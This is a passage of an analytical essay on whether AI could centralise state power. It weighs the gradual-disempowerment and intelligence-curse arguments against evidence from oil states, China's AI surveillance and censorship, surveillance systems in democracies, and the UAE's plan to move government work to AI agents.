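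Meanwhile governments would automate their own work, partly to save money and partly because rival countries were doing it. If a government could control its AI officials, they wouldn't take bribes, build personal followings or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. The same qualities would make AI attractive for the police and the army, where it would remove the kind of discretion that South Korean officers used in 2024. Better surveillance might also let a government stop protests before they grew.

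AI could draft laws, interpret them and perhaps decide court cases. Citizens can question a human official, but an AI system's reasons might be too complex for anyone to review without using more AI.

Elections would continue throughout, but ministers would ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law meant, so it would matter less which ministers voters had chosen. Taking away civil liberties would also harm a government less if it no longer needed the people who lost them.

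Perhaps few people would object, because life could be good. Kulveit and colleagues think such a state might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. In their worst case, people eventually can't get even food and shelter, but citizens could lose most of their influence long before that, while growing richer.

No step requires anyone to plot or any AI system to disobey. For example, a tax office and a court each buy software that works. Making each system do what its operator wants would not help, because the problem comes from all the operators getting what they want.

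Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI and sharing out the money, would make citizens depend on a government that no longer depended on them. It would give the government economic leverage just as citizens lost their own.

Most of these steps are believable because they need only ordinary motives. The weak step is from the government needing citizens less to votes deciding less, because a party needs votes to win office no matter who pays the taxes. Reliance on AI advice might well weaken elections, but Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate by how much, and ministers already rely on unelected civil servants.

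"Gradual Disempowerment" also doesn't assume that a small group is in command. It suggests that politicians as well as voters might lose control of decisions, in which case nobody would be ruling through the machines. That wouldn't be a centralised AI state, but anyone who later took command of the system would already have most of what they needed to create one.

### AI income as oil income

Some governments already get their income largely from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most sell oil. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI will put every government in this position.

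The name "intelligence curse" comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government funded by oil gains little by educating people, because it doesn't need their taxes. Drago and Laine expect governments funded by AI profits to reason the same way. Parents may still want human teachers for their children, but that won't help if nobody with money has a reason to fund the schools.

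"Gradual Disempowerment" predicts that AI will weaken citizens' bargaining power more than oil does. Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries and train people to work in them because its oil will run out. AI won't run out, so a state that relies on it wouldn't have that reason. An oil state also still needs people to staff its army and ministries, whereas AI could do those jobs.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) takes the comparison too far when it claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, quoted by Drago and Laine, show that this is badly wrong about Oman. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had a resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person and an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell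 from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor.

Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they face a credible threat of revolt. Omanis got hospitals because their sultan had reason to fear them, so oil income does not always lead to neglect. But Drago and Laine expect surveillance and cheap drones to remove rulers' fear of revolt.

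AI also differs from oil in a way that makes it look less dangerous. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013) cites a standard definition of a rentier state, in which foreigners pay the rents and the money goes directly to the state. AI profits would go to private companies first, and the government would have to make them pay. It would then depend on a few very powerful companies for revenue instead of millions of taxpayers.

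### What oil has done to governments

The political scientist Michael Ross reviews hundreds of studies in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015) and finds strong evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Since 1960, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico has successfully become democratic.

Ross rejects the idea that bad government leads to more oil production, rather than the other way round. He argues that bad government reduces production because companies avoid investing in dictatorships and war zones. Rich democracies attract about ten times as much foreign investment in mining per square kilometre as developing or formerly Soviet countries do. If oil had no political effect, troubled countries should therefore produce less of it.

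Haber and Menaldo made the most prominent challenge in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They assembled data going back to 1800 and allowed for lasting differences between countries, such as culture or geography, that might explain both oil wealth and dictatorship. They found no resource curse, and judged that 45 of 53 countries that relied on resources had been unaffected or had benefited.

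Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the link between oil and democracy depends on the period. No country produced oil before 1860, and as late as 1949 only four produced at least $100 worth per person. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Haber and Menaldo had also noticed that their resource-rich countries grew slightly more democratic over time, but countries without oil had moved much further towards democracy.

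Andersen and Ross attribute the change to what governments across the developing world did in the 1970s, when they nationalised their oil industries or forced better contracts on foreign companies. Until then, a few Western companies had kept most of the profit. The timing fits, but the price of oil also soared in those years, so it's hard to tell how much of the change was due to governments taking a larger share and how much to higher prices.

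If they are right, AI will end governments' dependence on taxpayers only where governments get the profits from it. AI companies are now in roughly the position oil companies were in before 1970.

All this evidence concerns dictatorships. Ross describes the results for democracies as ambiguous. Some studies find that oil makes democracies more stable, others find no effect, and a few find that it helps rich democracies with strong institutions and harms the rest. There are too few oil-rich democracies to settle the question.

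Research on local government comes closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Studies in the United States, Brazil and Argentina, which Ross summarises, found that elected local officials lost elections less often and stayed in office longer when their governments received oil money or similar windfalls. In Brazil, windfalls also brought less educated candidates for mayor and more corruption. But voters may just have re-elected officials because they liked the extra spending, and one Brazilian study found that the officials' electoral advantage soon faded.

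### Norway's head start

Norway is the usual counterexample. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per Norwegian, yet the country remains one of the most democratic in the world. According to *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* (Listhaug, 2005), Norway used state institutions to bring the oil under political control. The government was heavily involved in production, and the tax system secured the state a large share. Researchers at Stanford University's energy programme, PESD, describe the history as messy but conclude that Norway's system of governance could curb the excesses of the national oil company, Statoil, when necessary.

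Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, doubts that other countries can easily copy Norway, because it already had honest officials, working courts and an active press. But many of the countries likely to collect large AI profits have these too. The United States and Britain are more like Norway before its oil boom than like Equatorial Guinea.

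Norway is an imperfect model because oil replaced so little of what Norwegians did for their government. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of state revenue, compared with about 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, and Norwegians still work, pay taxes, and staff the police and the army. Norway shows that a good democracy can handle a large income that its people didn't earn, but we can't infer from it what would happen if the government didn't need their work at all.

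### Pensioners and other voters who don't work

Retired people can't strike, rarely serve in the army and pay little tax on wages. Yet state pensions are among the largest items of public spending in most rich democracies, and politicians are afraid to cut them. People with disabilities and parents at home with small children also win support from the state without doing paid work, and their votes count as much as anyone's. If people outside the workforce can win this much support as a minority, they should win even more as a majority.

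This objection targets the weak step in the argument. *How to Count AIs* (2026) makes a general version of it, arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Drago and Laine partly agree. They list votes and economic usefulness as separate reasons why governments care about people, and they think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse.

A tax on AI could probably raise the money. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) tests the claim that such a tax would defeat itself by driving AI away. In the simulation, a tax that discouraged the supply of AI cut output to about 78 per cent of its untaxed level and raised 5 to 25 per cent less than it would have if supply had not responded. But higher tax rates still raised more money. The simulation limits how much damage the tax can do in each period, so a rate high enough to defeat itself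 might still exist.

Voters might not get the money. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) notes that countries with free elections also have great inequalities of wealth and power, and calls it delusional to expect democracy to control AI companies. That is too sweeping, since elected governments also built the welfare state, but it's fair to warn that the right to vote for a share doesn't guarantee one.

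A better reply is that pensioners have always had the support of workers, who have retired parents and expect to retire themselves. A government that cancelled elections to cut pensions would have to deal not only with the elderly but also with nurses, lorry drivers and soldiers, who could bring the country to a halt. Workers could no longer protect pensioners in this way if the country didn't need their work.

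Pensioners also depend on workers for money. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that payroll taxes generally fund retirement and health care, so replacing workers with AI shrinks this revenue just when more people need support. A government would have to choose to replace the lost revenue with a different tax, such as one on companies' use of AI.

The reply is convincing about a government that defies an election, but much less so about one that accepts the result. As long as leaders leave office when they lose, they have to please voters, whether or not those voters have jobs. But in the election model, leaders accept defeat because defiance would leave them worse off, in large part because people can refuse to work or fight. Voters who slowly lost that bargaining power could therefore keep most of their influence for years, yet have little protection against the first leader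 who ignored a result.

Nobody can test this against history, because every electorate so far has included the people who kept the country running. Voters still have both kinds of leverage. They could use them now to secure a share of AI profits or to divide command of automated forces, but they would have to act while everything still seemed to be working.

### Hammond's shrinking state

Kulveit and colleagues assume that governments will be competent enough to adopt AI and tax it. Samuel Hammond doubts this, at least for the United States. In *AI and Leviathan* (2023), an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, he predicts that AI will make slow governments break up or retreat to a few basic functions, while private organisations take over the rest.

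He uses taxis as a small-scale model. Cities used to license taxis and regulate their quality. Then ride-sharing apps offered a better service, often breaking the rules, and in New York taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 per cent to about 10 per cent in five years. The apps' ratings and monitoring replaced much of the city's regulation.

Hammond expects the same in one area after another. In his timeline, tax revenue falls in the early 2030s as income shifts from labour to capital and AI accountants make everyone's finances too complicated to audit. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, so businesses take their disputes to private arbitrators. Later, neighbourhoods buy their own drones and run their own face recognition. By the 2040s some cities have become company towns with checkpoints, and only these scattered pockets of order keep the United States from being a failed state.

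He calls this informed speculation, and the later dates deserve little weight. But his story is a reason to doubt the idea of a centralised AI state. In it, the federal government couldn't build its own cloud computing system, and a government that can't buy software competently will also struggle to build a robot army.

Hammond doesn't think this will happen everywhere. He expects other countries to become police states or Gulf-style monarchies, and some to remain open societies with capable digital governments like Estonia's. He also expects strong states to use AI to conquer failed neighbours, so a country that fragments could end up ruled by a more centralised one.

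Private rule might not give ordinary people more leverage either. Hammond points out that people can leave a company town they dislike, which gives its owners a reason to treat them well. But this only works if other towns want them, and a family with no capital or useful work to offer might not find one that does.

Hammond and Kulveit and colleagues both predict that income will shift from workers to the owners of AI, but they disagree about whether governments can tax it. The history of oil suggests that governments can seize profits that companies have long kept, but AI companies, unlike oil fields, can move abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* finds that the danger of companies leaving is serious if America taxes AI providers at home, but not if a country like Britain taxes the value its own users get from imported AI. Governments may therefore be able to collect more than Hammond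 expects, if they choose the right tax and can still enforce it.

### What would tell centralisation from fragmentation

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of the economy and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. These measures would show whether people were losing economic influence, but not who was gaining it. Hammond also expects workers to lose income, so other measures would better distinguish Hammond's prediction from theirs.

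| What to watch | If power is centralising | If power is fragmenting |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | Total revenue holds up while AI companies pay more of it | Total revenue falls and tax audits become rare |
| Security | The government commands most drones, cameras and robots | Companies, cities and neighbourhoods run their own |
| Disputes | State courts or agencies settle them | Private arbitrators settle them |
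| After a crisis | Emergency powers stay in force | Private providers take over the response |

Drago and Laine provide a baseline for tax. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They would take a rise towards the oil states' pattern as a sign that the curse had begun. But the share could also rise because income tax was collapsing and nothing had replaced it, which would fit Hammond's story. Telling the two apart requires tracking total revenue as well as the corporate share.

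The signs may also conflict. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) observes that governments have expanded their powers in emergencies, often bypassing democratic checks. It also observes that software that manages workers individually is shifting power from workers to companies. Both could happen in the same country, making the state stronger in security and companies stronger in everything else.

Outsourcing is the hardest sign to interpret. Hammond treats a government that runs on private contracts as weak, but a president might control a privately built system as firmly as one built by civil servants. We would learn more from a serious disagreement between a government and a company it relied on than from the contracts alone, because we could see which of them had to give way.

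## China's automated surveillance and the limits of prediction

A government with drones would still need to know whom to threaten, and China has built one of the most elaborate systems for finding out. Its police run facial recognition on street cameras, its censors filter social media automatically, and during the pandemic colour codes on people's phones could determine who was allowed to travel. China is therefore the best available test of whether AI can do police work, as premise 3 of the dependence argument requires.

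### Facial recognition and protest

The strongest evidence that these systems help rulers comes from *AI-tocracy*, a study by the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). It matched news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly three million government purchases. In 28,023 of these purchases, police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

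Police bought more of this technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government below the province) rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 events, purchases in the next quarter rose by 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 of a contract. The average was 1.7 contracts a quarter.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy AI where they expect protests, and a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused them. To avoid this problem, the researchers used the weather, which nobody controls. Some weather makes protests more likely, particularly on days when people elsewhere in China are already protesting. They found that the same favourable weather led to less unrest where police had already bought more AI. One standard deviation more AI cut the effect of the weather by a quarter, and AI and cameras together cut it by about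 half. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools.

Unlike the weather, the purchases weren't random, so something else about those prefectures might explain part of the result. In the simplest version of the test, the effect is also barely distinguishable from chance. Still, the study measures an effect on real unrest, which most writing about AI and dictatorship doesn't do. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason China is stable.

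They also found that police departments hired fewer officers a year after buying facial recognition, and that a larger share of the new recruits went to desk jobs. The dependence argument predicts this, although desk officers can still refuse orders.

Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) report in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* that the China Dissent Monitor, a project that counts protests, has recorded more of them even as surveillance has grown. This is consistent with the weather result, because unpaid wages and land seizures can provoke more protests than AI stops. Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may be preventing some dissent, and say it has made anonymous organising much harder.

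### The calibration dilemma

Police can use facial recognition to find someone they already suspect, but Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI will never pick out future opponents from a whole population well enough to give a ruler secure control.

Any system that predicts threats needs a threshold score above which it flags someone. If the threshold is low, the system flags many innocent people, which wastes police time and angers those it flags. Raising the threshold reduces these errors but misses more real opponents, who can then organise undisturbed. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. They think it makes governments alternate between the two errors, tightening control until there is a backlash and then suddenly loosening it.

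The main example is the Health Code, an app that gave each user a green, yellow or red status during China's "zero-covid" policy. A red code could confine someone to their home. Some people got a red code by mistake and went into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal.

In 2022 a corruption scandal set off a run on rural banks in Henan province. When depositors planned to travel there to protest, local officials reportedly turned their health codes red to stop them. Depositors protested anyway, and a demonstration that July ended in violence.

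Anger at the wider restrictions grew too. In October 2022 somebody hung banners on a Beijing bridge attacking the surveillance state and the "dictator". The next month, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to search for. On 7 December the government announced its biggest loosening of restrictions since the pandemic began. It also detained or pressured some of the protesters.

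These events are weaker evidence for the dilemma than Anastasopoulos and Lian suggest. The Henan officials knew who the depositors were and abused a system that let them act on that knowledge, so the problem wasn't a statistical error. People hated the zero-covid lockdowns, which a perfectly accurate app would still have enforced. The economy was also under strain, which gave the government another reason to change course. The protests do show that a system for tracking individuals can fail to stop a crowd when people across the country are angry about the same thing.

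### Ten threats in a million

The statistical argument doesn't depend on these cases. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and is 99 per cent accurate. Suppose this means that it classifies 99 per cent of threats and 99 per cent of innocent people correctly. It then catches

10 × 0.99 = 9.9 threats

and wrongly flags

999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 innocent people.

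If a prediction system screens a million people, ten of whom are real threats, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent, it will be right about nearly everyone. But it will flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of the people it flags will be a threat.

Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that no amount of computing power can change this. But the result is very sensitive to accuracy:

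| Accuracy | Threats caught | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | about 10 | about 1,000 | 1% |
| 99.99% | about 10 | about 100 | 9% |
| 99.999% | about 10 | about 10 | 50% |

With a system that is 99.99 per cent accurate, the police have about 110 people to investigate in a population of a million. An ordinary police force could visit all of them in a week or two. Across China's 1.4 billion people, the system would produce about 140,000 false alarms, compared with 14 million at 99 per cent accuracy. Better AI could therefore help a great deal. Some trade-off would remain unless the system were perfect, but a ruler can tolerate a small one.

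A second system, also 99 per cent accurate, could clear all but about 100 of the 10,000 innocent people flagged by the first, provided the two systems made unrelated mistakes. That is unlikely if both learned from the same police files. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect human officers to do the checking, and warn that alerts would pile up faster than officers could read them. If AI did the checking, this backlog would mostly disappear.

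It is unclear whether anyone can reach 99.99 per cent, and even the 99 per cent figure is an illustration, not a measurement of a real system. Software can get steadily better at recognising a face because the face changes little from one day to the next. But whether somebody will join a protest next month may depend on an argument they haven't had yet. Two people with the same grievances, friends and phone records can behave differently, and no system can tell them apart from that information alone.

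### Evasion, bad reports and rulers who don't mind

Two of the other difficulties that Anastasopoulos and Lian raise are harder for better AI to remove.

People change their behaviour once they know what a system looks for. They invent code words, leave their phones at home or talk in person. Hong Kong's protesters used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras. A system trained on last year's signs of dissent will miss new ones, and people will adapt again after it is retrained. But a movement whose members can't use phones or write plainly will find it harder to recruit strangers, so a ruler may benefit from surveillance even if it catches few people.

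Fear partly substitutes for actual monitoring. Since nobody knows exactly what the cameras can do, people may censor themselves well beyond what the state can monitor. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this a bluff and expect it to weaken as people see the machines make mistakes. Self-censorship also hides discontent from the ruler, because people who pretend to be loyal look loyal in the data.

The other difficulty is that officials distort what they report. Local officials have a reason to hide unrest if their superiors demand stability, or to invent threats if their superiors demand vigilance. The companies that sell the software have a reason to exaggerate its accuracy. A central government can install sensors that bypass local officials, or use AI to monitor them, but it still has to trust whoever installs and maintains the equipment.

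The dilemma also assumes that false positives harm the ruler. In Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, they seem to have done it little harm. Police there use a database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines medical, location, electricity and communications records with camera footage. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reports that although the cameras use advanced image recognition, simple rules rather than machine-learned predictions determine who is detained. Officials can enter such things as a donation to a mosque or preaching without permission. A government trying to control an entire minority has little reason to make its list of individuals more accurate.

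How much false positives harm a ruler depends partly on how much he needs the people he wrongs. If they are workers, taxpayers or the brothers of soldiers, their anger is dangerous. If machines did the work and the fighting, he could make many more mistakes before they threatened his rule. The calibration dilemma is therefore strongest while rulers depend on their people, which makes it a poor reason to think rulers always will.

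### Censors who learn from censored speech

Repression can also make a censor's AI less effective. The AI learns to recognize dangerous speech from examples, but there are few of these in a repressive country because people avoid saying dangerous things in public.

Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, used a model from an unnamed Chinese social media company to score how politically sensitive 10 million posts were on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter (Farrell, 2023, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*). Yang's paper, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, reports that AI censors less accurately as repression increases, especially during political crises. In a crisis, when a government most needs its censors, people suddenly start saying what they had kept to themselves, and their posts are unlike anything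 in the AI's training data.

Adding more Chinese posts barely improved accuracy, since they had the same gaps. Adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which the Chinese government doesn't censor, improved it significantly. China's censors may therefore depend on free countries for examples of free speech. The worldwide totalitarian state that Caplan fears would have no free countries to supply them.

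Censorship also affects software that isn't used for censoring. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, trained language software separately on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, and on the Chinese Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks. The two versions associated very different adjectives with democracy, freedom and collective action. A government that used software trained on censored text to analyse its citizens' complaints could misread them.

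The data problem is limited to what people write, so facial recognition doesn't become less accurate when people stop complaining online. A government might also let its security services use uncensored foreign models while banning them for everyone else.

Another commenter on Farrell's article doubted that China's leaders need good data on public opinion at all, because the Communist Party has ruled since 1949 with reports from local officials and informers who listen to their neighbours. That is a fair point about how long the Party can last, but it doesn't support the case for a centralised AI state, because informers are among the people AI was supposed to replace. Carrozza and colleagues say that China's control still rests on a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations.

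### Somebody has to knock on the door

Even if a system identifies the right person, the government still has to act on that information. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) argues that enforcement is separate from surveillance, and that the people who enforce a ruler's orders can still shirk, defect or disobey.

Iran's government, for example, installed AI cameras on streets after the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests began in 2022, to detect women who broke the law on covering their hair. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that women kept defying the law in public. A camera can record a woman's uncovered hair, but punishing her takes police, courts or employers, and punishing thousands of women takes many of them. In January 2026 the government still needed men to fire on the crowds.

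AI may still reduce a ruler's dependence on people for surveillance. In an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, says that a government has to worry about its human informers having their own interests, and that using a machine might remove that worry. She also expects activists to use the same technology to fight back, and doesn't predict who will gain more.

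But if a government replaced its informers with machines and kept its police, the danger of refusal would shift to the police. That danger might even grow, because better detection produces more names and so more arrests for officers to make, and some officers will recognise a neighbour or a cousin on the list. Ukraine's robots suggest that machines won't replace these officers soon.

The best reply to Lian is that a government can punish people without arresting them. An official made it hard for the Henan depositors to travel by changing a colour on their phones, and station staff who had no idea why it had changed could turn them away. As people rely on their phones for more of daily life, a government can do more harm by cutting off their access to services such as train tickets or bank accounts. Few of the people who carry out such a punishment know they are doing it, so few can refuse.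 This kind of punishment is much less useful against people who have already gathered to protest.

### The same tools in democracies

Democracies have built similar systems. Sania and colleagues compared six, following each through ten stages from the first idea to its current use:

| System | Where | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Combines records to flag people to police |
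| Sfera | Moscow, Russia | Recognises faces in the metro |
| Lavender | Israel, used in Gaza | Recommends people as military targets |
| Flock Safety | United States | Reads car number plates |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Look for suspects in public places |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam, Netherlands | Flags possible welfare fraud |

They found that democracies and dictatorships share many of the features that help authoritarian rule, including the merging of databases built for other purposes, gaps in the law, and human checks that are mostly a formality. They had expected these features to differ greatly between the two.

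Sfera began as a convenient way to pay for the metro. By 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests, and former protesters reported arrests just before major holidays. The police already knew whom they wanted, so they didn't need to predict anything about strangers. A man identified through the metro's cameras after a one-person demonstration won his case at the European Court of Human Rights, but Russia had stopped recognising the court the year before.

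Lavender, the Israeli army's AI targeting system, shows how cursory human review can be. The army says that analysts verify each target against international law and its own rules. Investigative reports say that they spent about 20 seconds confirming that the target was male, even though the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. If so, a democracy accepted false positives that killed people, though the people at risk were not its voters.

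The American system is the least centralised of the six. Flock Safety, a private company, has cameras in more than 6,000 cities. Businesses, homeowners' associations and police departments all use them. Police have to record a reason for each search, but the entries are often too vague to audit. Informal sharing has also let federal agencies bypass state laws that restrict access to the data. Sania and colleagues think this network may be harder to dismantle than a central one, because no single authority is responsible for it. But a president who wanted to control it would have to deal with thousands of owners.

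We can't judge from the comparison how close any of these democracies is to authoritarian rule. The researchers chose systems with enough public documentation and looked for features that enable abuse, leaving features that prevent it to later work. SlimmeCheck, one of their cases, shows why preventive features matter. When Amsterdam tested it, its developers found that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones, and the city shut it down after a series of audits. It is the only one of the six systems that officials have formally dismantled.

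Carrozza and colleagues worry most about countries in between, such as Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia, whose governments are interested in buying facial recognition and other surveillance systems. China spent decades building a network of local officials and informers before it added AI. A government without such a network can now buy some of the same ability to watch its population, and Chinese companies are increasingly ready to sell it. Beraja and colleagues found that winning a police contract after local unrest tripled the likelihood that a company would begin exporting. Once a government has connected the cameras to its national identity database, even a successor elected to remove them would find it hard to do so.

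## The Emirates' plan for AI agents in government, and the engineers it would depend on

Even a government with cameras and censorship software needs officials to issue permits, audit tax returns, pay suppliers and draft laws, and these officials can stall an order just as military officers can. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven monarchies on the Gulf, has announced one of the boldest plans so far for giving such work to AI.

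On 23 April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI carries out a series of tasks on its own instead of only answering questions. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* quotes him promising "autonomous execution and decision-making". He also said the government would judge ministers partly by how fast they adopted agentic AI.

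The plan covers office work, so it tests premise 3 of the dependence argument (that AI can do the work of the people a ruler needs) only for clerks, not soldiers. It also bears on premise 5 (that a few people can hold command), because somebody has to build and run the agents. Gunitsky, a political scientist, and Schneier, a security expert, argue in *The AI Autocrat* (2026) that a ruler who automated his state would come to depend on a few engineers whose work he could not judge.

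### What half of a government means

The target covers internal operations and services to the public. The internal operations are human resources, finance, procurement and internal audit, according to *Al Gergawi* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM on a speech by Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister in charge of the project. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court, the two bodies closest to the rulers, each have a higher target of 75 per cent, according to Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*.

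A team in each ministry, headed by the minister, sets the targets and chooses the indicators, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026). Ministers who will be judged on their speed therefore help decide what counts as finished. A ministry that counted procedures could reach 50 per cent by automating the easy half. The count would also treat renewing a passport as equal to cancelling a residence permit, though only cancelling a permit gives an official much power over anyone.

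The minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, said in October that the 50 per cent figure came from a survey of all government services. About 70 per cent of services could tolerate some use of AI, while a mistake in the other 30 per cent would do too much harm, Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* reports. To reach 50 per cent, ministries would have to convert about five in seven of the services they consider safe enough.

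Al Olama also ruled out letting agents make any decision that could affect a person's livelihood, according to Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026). Taken literally, this would exclude agents from many decisions, including those on residence permits, because most people in the Emirates are foreigners whose right to stay usually depends on a job. Yet services for residents are among the first that the government plans to convert. Perhaps agents will approve routine applications and leave refusals to officials. Khaleej Times' *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI* (2026) describes some safeguards: an agent must get the customer's approval before acting, customers can object, and an employee takes over unusual cases.

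### Who answers for the agents

Al Olama says that if an AI agent harms a citizen, the institution that deployed it is responsible. Every federal AI agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions and reasoning, and people and other AI systems audit the logs.

This makes it clear whom to blame within the government, but it gives citizens little power to enforce anything, because the ministries answer to rulers whom citizens cannot vote out.

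The control tower would also make refusal harder. Officials can quietly delay an order and leave little trace, but the log would record every step an agent took or failed to take. The log would also preserve evidence of unlawful orders, but this would help only if someone independent of the person giving the orders could read it.

### Seven months of preparation

The first four agents, launched in May, mostly help staff. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes one that checks data for tax audits, one that supports purchasing teams, one that finds information for customer-service employees, and one that manages IT services. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs was also running about 140 AI assistants by then.

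The project's first phase consisted of training, surveying services and setting priorities. In September the government was still reviewing ministries' proposed projects (WAM, *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase*, 2026). That month the Cabinet also approved 32 AI advisers, which analyse policies and laws and make recommendations to ministers (WAM, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages*, 2026). The Cabinet approved the overall strategy only in November. Mira, an assistant that will let people use government services in their own language, opens in March 2027 (WAM, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*, 2026).

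The promises have become more modest. The November strategy refers to models "supported by Agentic AI", which could describe an official with a good AI assistant. In May, Al Gergawi aimed to make complex decisions ten times faster. The November target is to halve the time that operations and strategies take. The later target is much easier to believe, though the two cover somewhat different work.

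Officials also say that AI will not replace people. Al Gergawi wants the 80,000 federal employees to do the work of 800,000. A government that achieved this would still depend on its existing staff, but it could do more without hiring new people who might object to an order. The Emirates' rulers also have a political reason to keep their staff, because government jobs are one way Gulf monarchies share oil income with their citizens.

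### Announcements elsewhere

At a forum in Moscow in 2025, the Russian minister for digital development said AI could replace half of state officials, or slightly more. The minister was describing what AI could do, not announcing a programme with a deadline.

Albania went further in name in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as "minister" for public procurement. He promised that it would free government contracts from corruption. But the decree that created the post made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so a human politician still answers for its work.

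The United States has no target like the Emirates', but in April 2026 the White House budget office disclosed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI in the federal government, 70 per cent more than in the last year of Joe Biden's presidency. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, warn that some of the plans would hand sensitive functions to AI. The total is a poor measure of how far this has gone, because it mixes plans with working systems and counts a minor office tool the same as a system that helps decide who gets a benefit. Still, a government can automate much of its work one project at a time without announcing that it means to.

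### The case for efficiency

The Emirati government publicly presents its plan as a way to save people the working hours they lose to paperwork, not as a means of control. An agent can handle an application at midnight in the applicant's own language, which matters in a country where most residents are foreigners, and each additional application costs little to process. An agent also has no relatives to favour and nothing to gain from a bribe, which was Rama's reason for appointing Diella.

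Ramos and Stojmenova Duh nevertheless call the plan reckless in *Beware of Government by AI*. Dutch authorities wrongly accused roughly 35,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, using a system that treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Australia's government pursued 433,000 welfare recipients for A$1.7 billion under its Robodebt scheme, which a Royal Commission later found "neither fair nor legal". A faulty agent can harm thousands of families before anyone notices, where a caseworker's mistake would harm one.

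Those systems were cruder than today's AI, and a good agent might make fewer mistakes than clerks. But journalists, courts and parliaments, rather than better software, ended both scandals, and the Dutch government resigned. These institutions are much weaker in the Emirates, so a bad rule there could do harm for longer.

### Able officials and loyal ones

An autocrat has another reason to want AI officials. With human subordinates, he faces a loyalty-competence trade-off, because able ones could overthrow him and loyal ones serve him badly. The general who wins wars is also the one best placed to stage a coup. Arendt wrote that totalitarian rulers replace talented people with "crackpots and fools", whose lack of ability is the best guarantee of their loyalty. A state run this way makes poor decisions and copes badly with crises.

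Gunitsky and Schneier see two ways AI might ease this trade-off. A ruler could use it to monitor his officials more closely, which would make able ones safer to employ, or to replace them.

China has tried monitoring its officials with a system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored.

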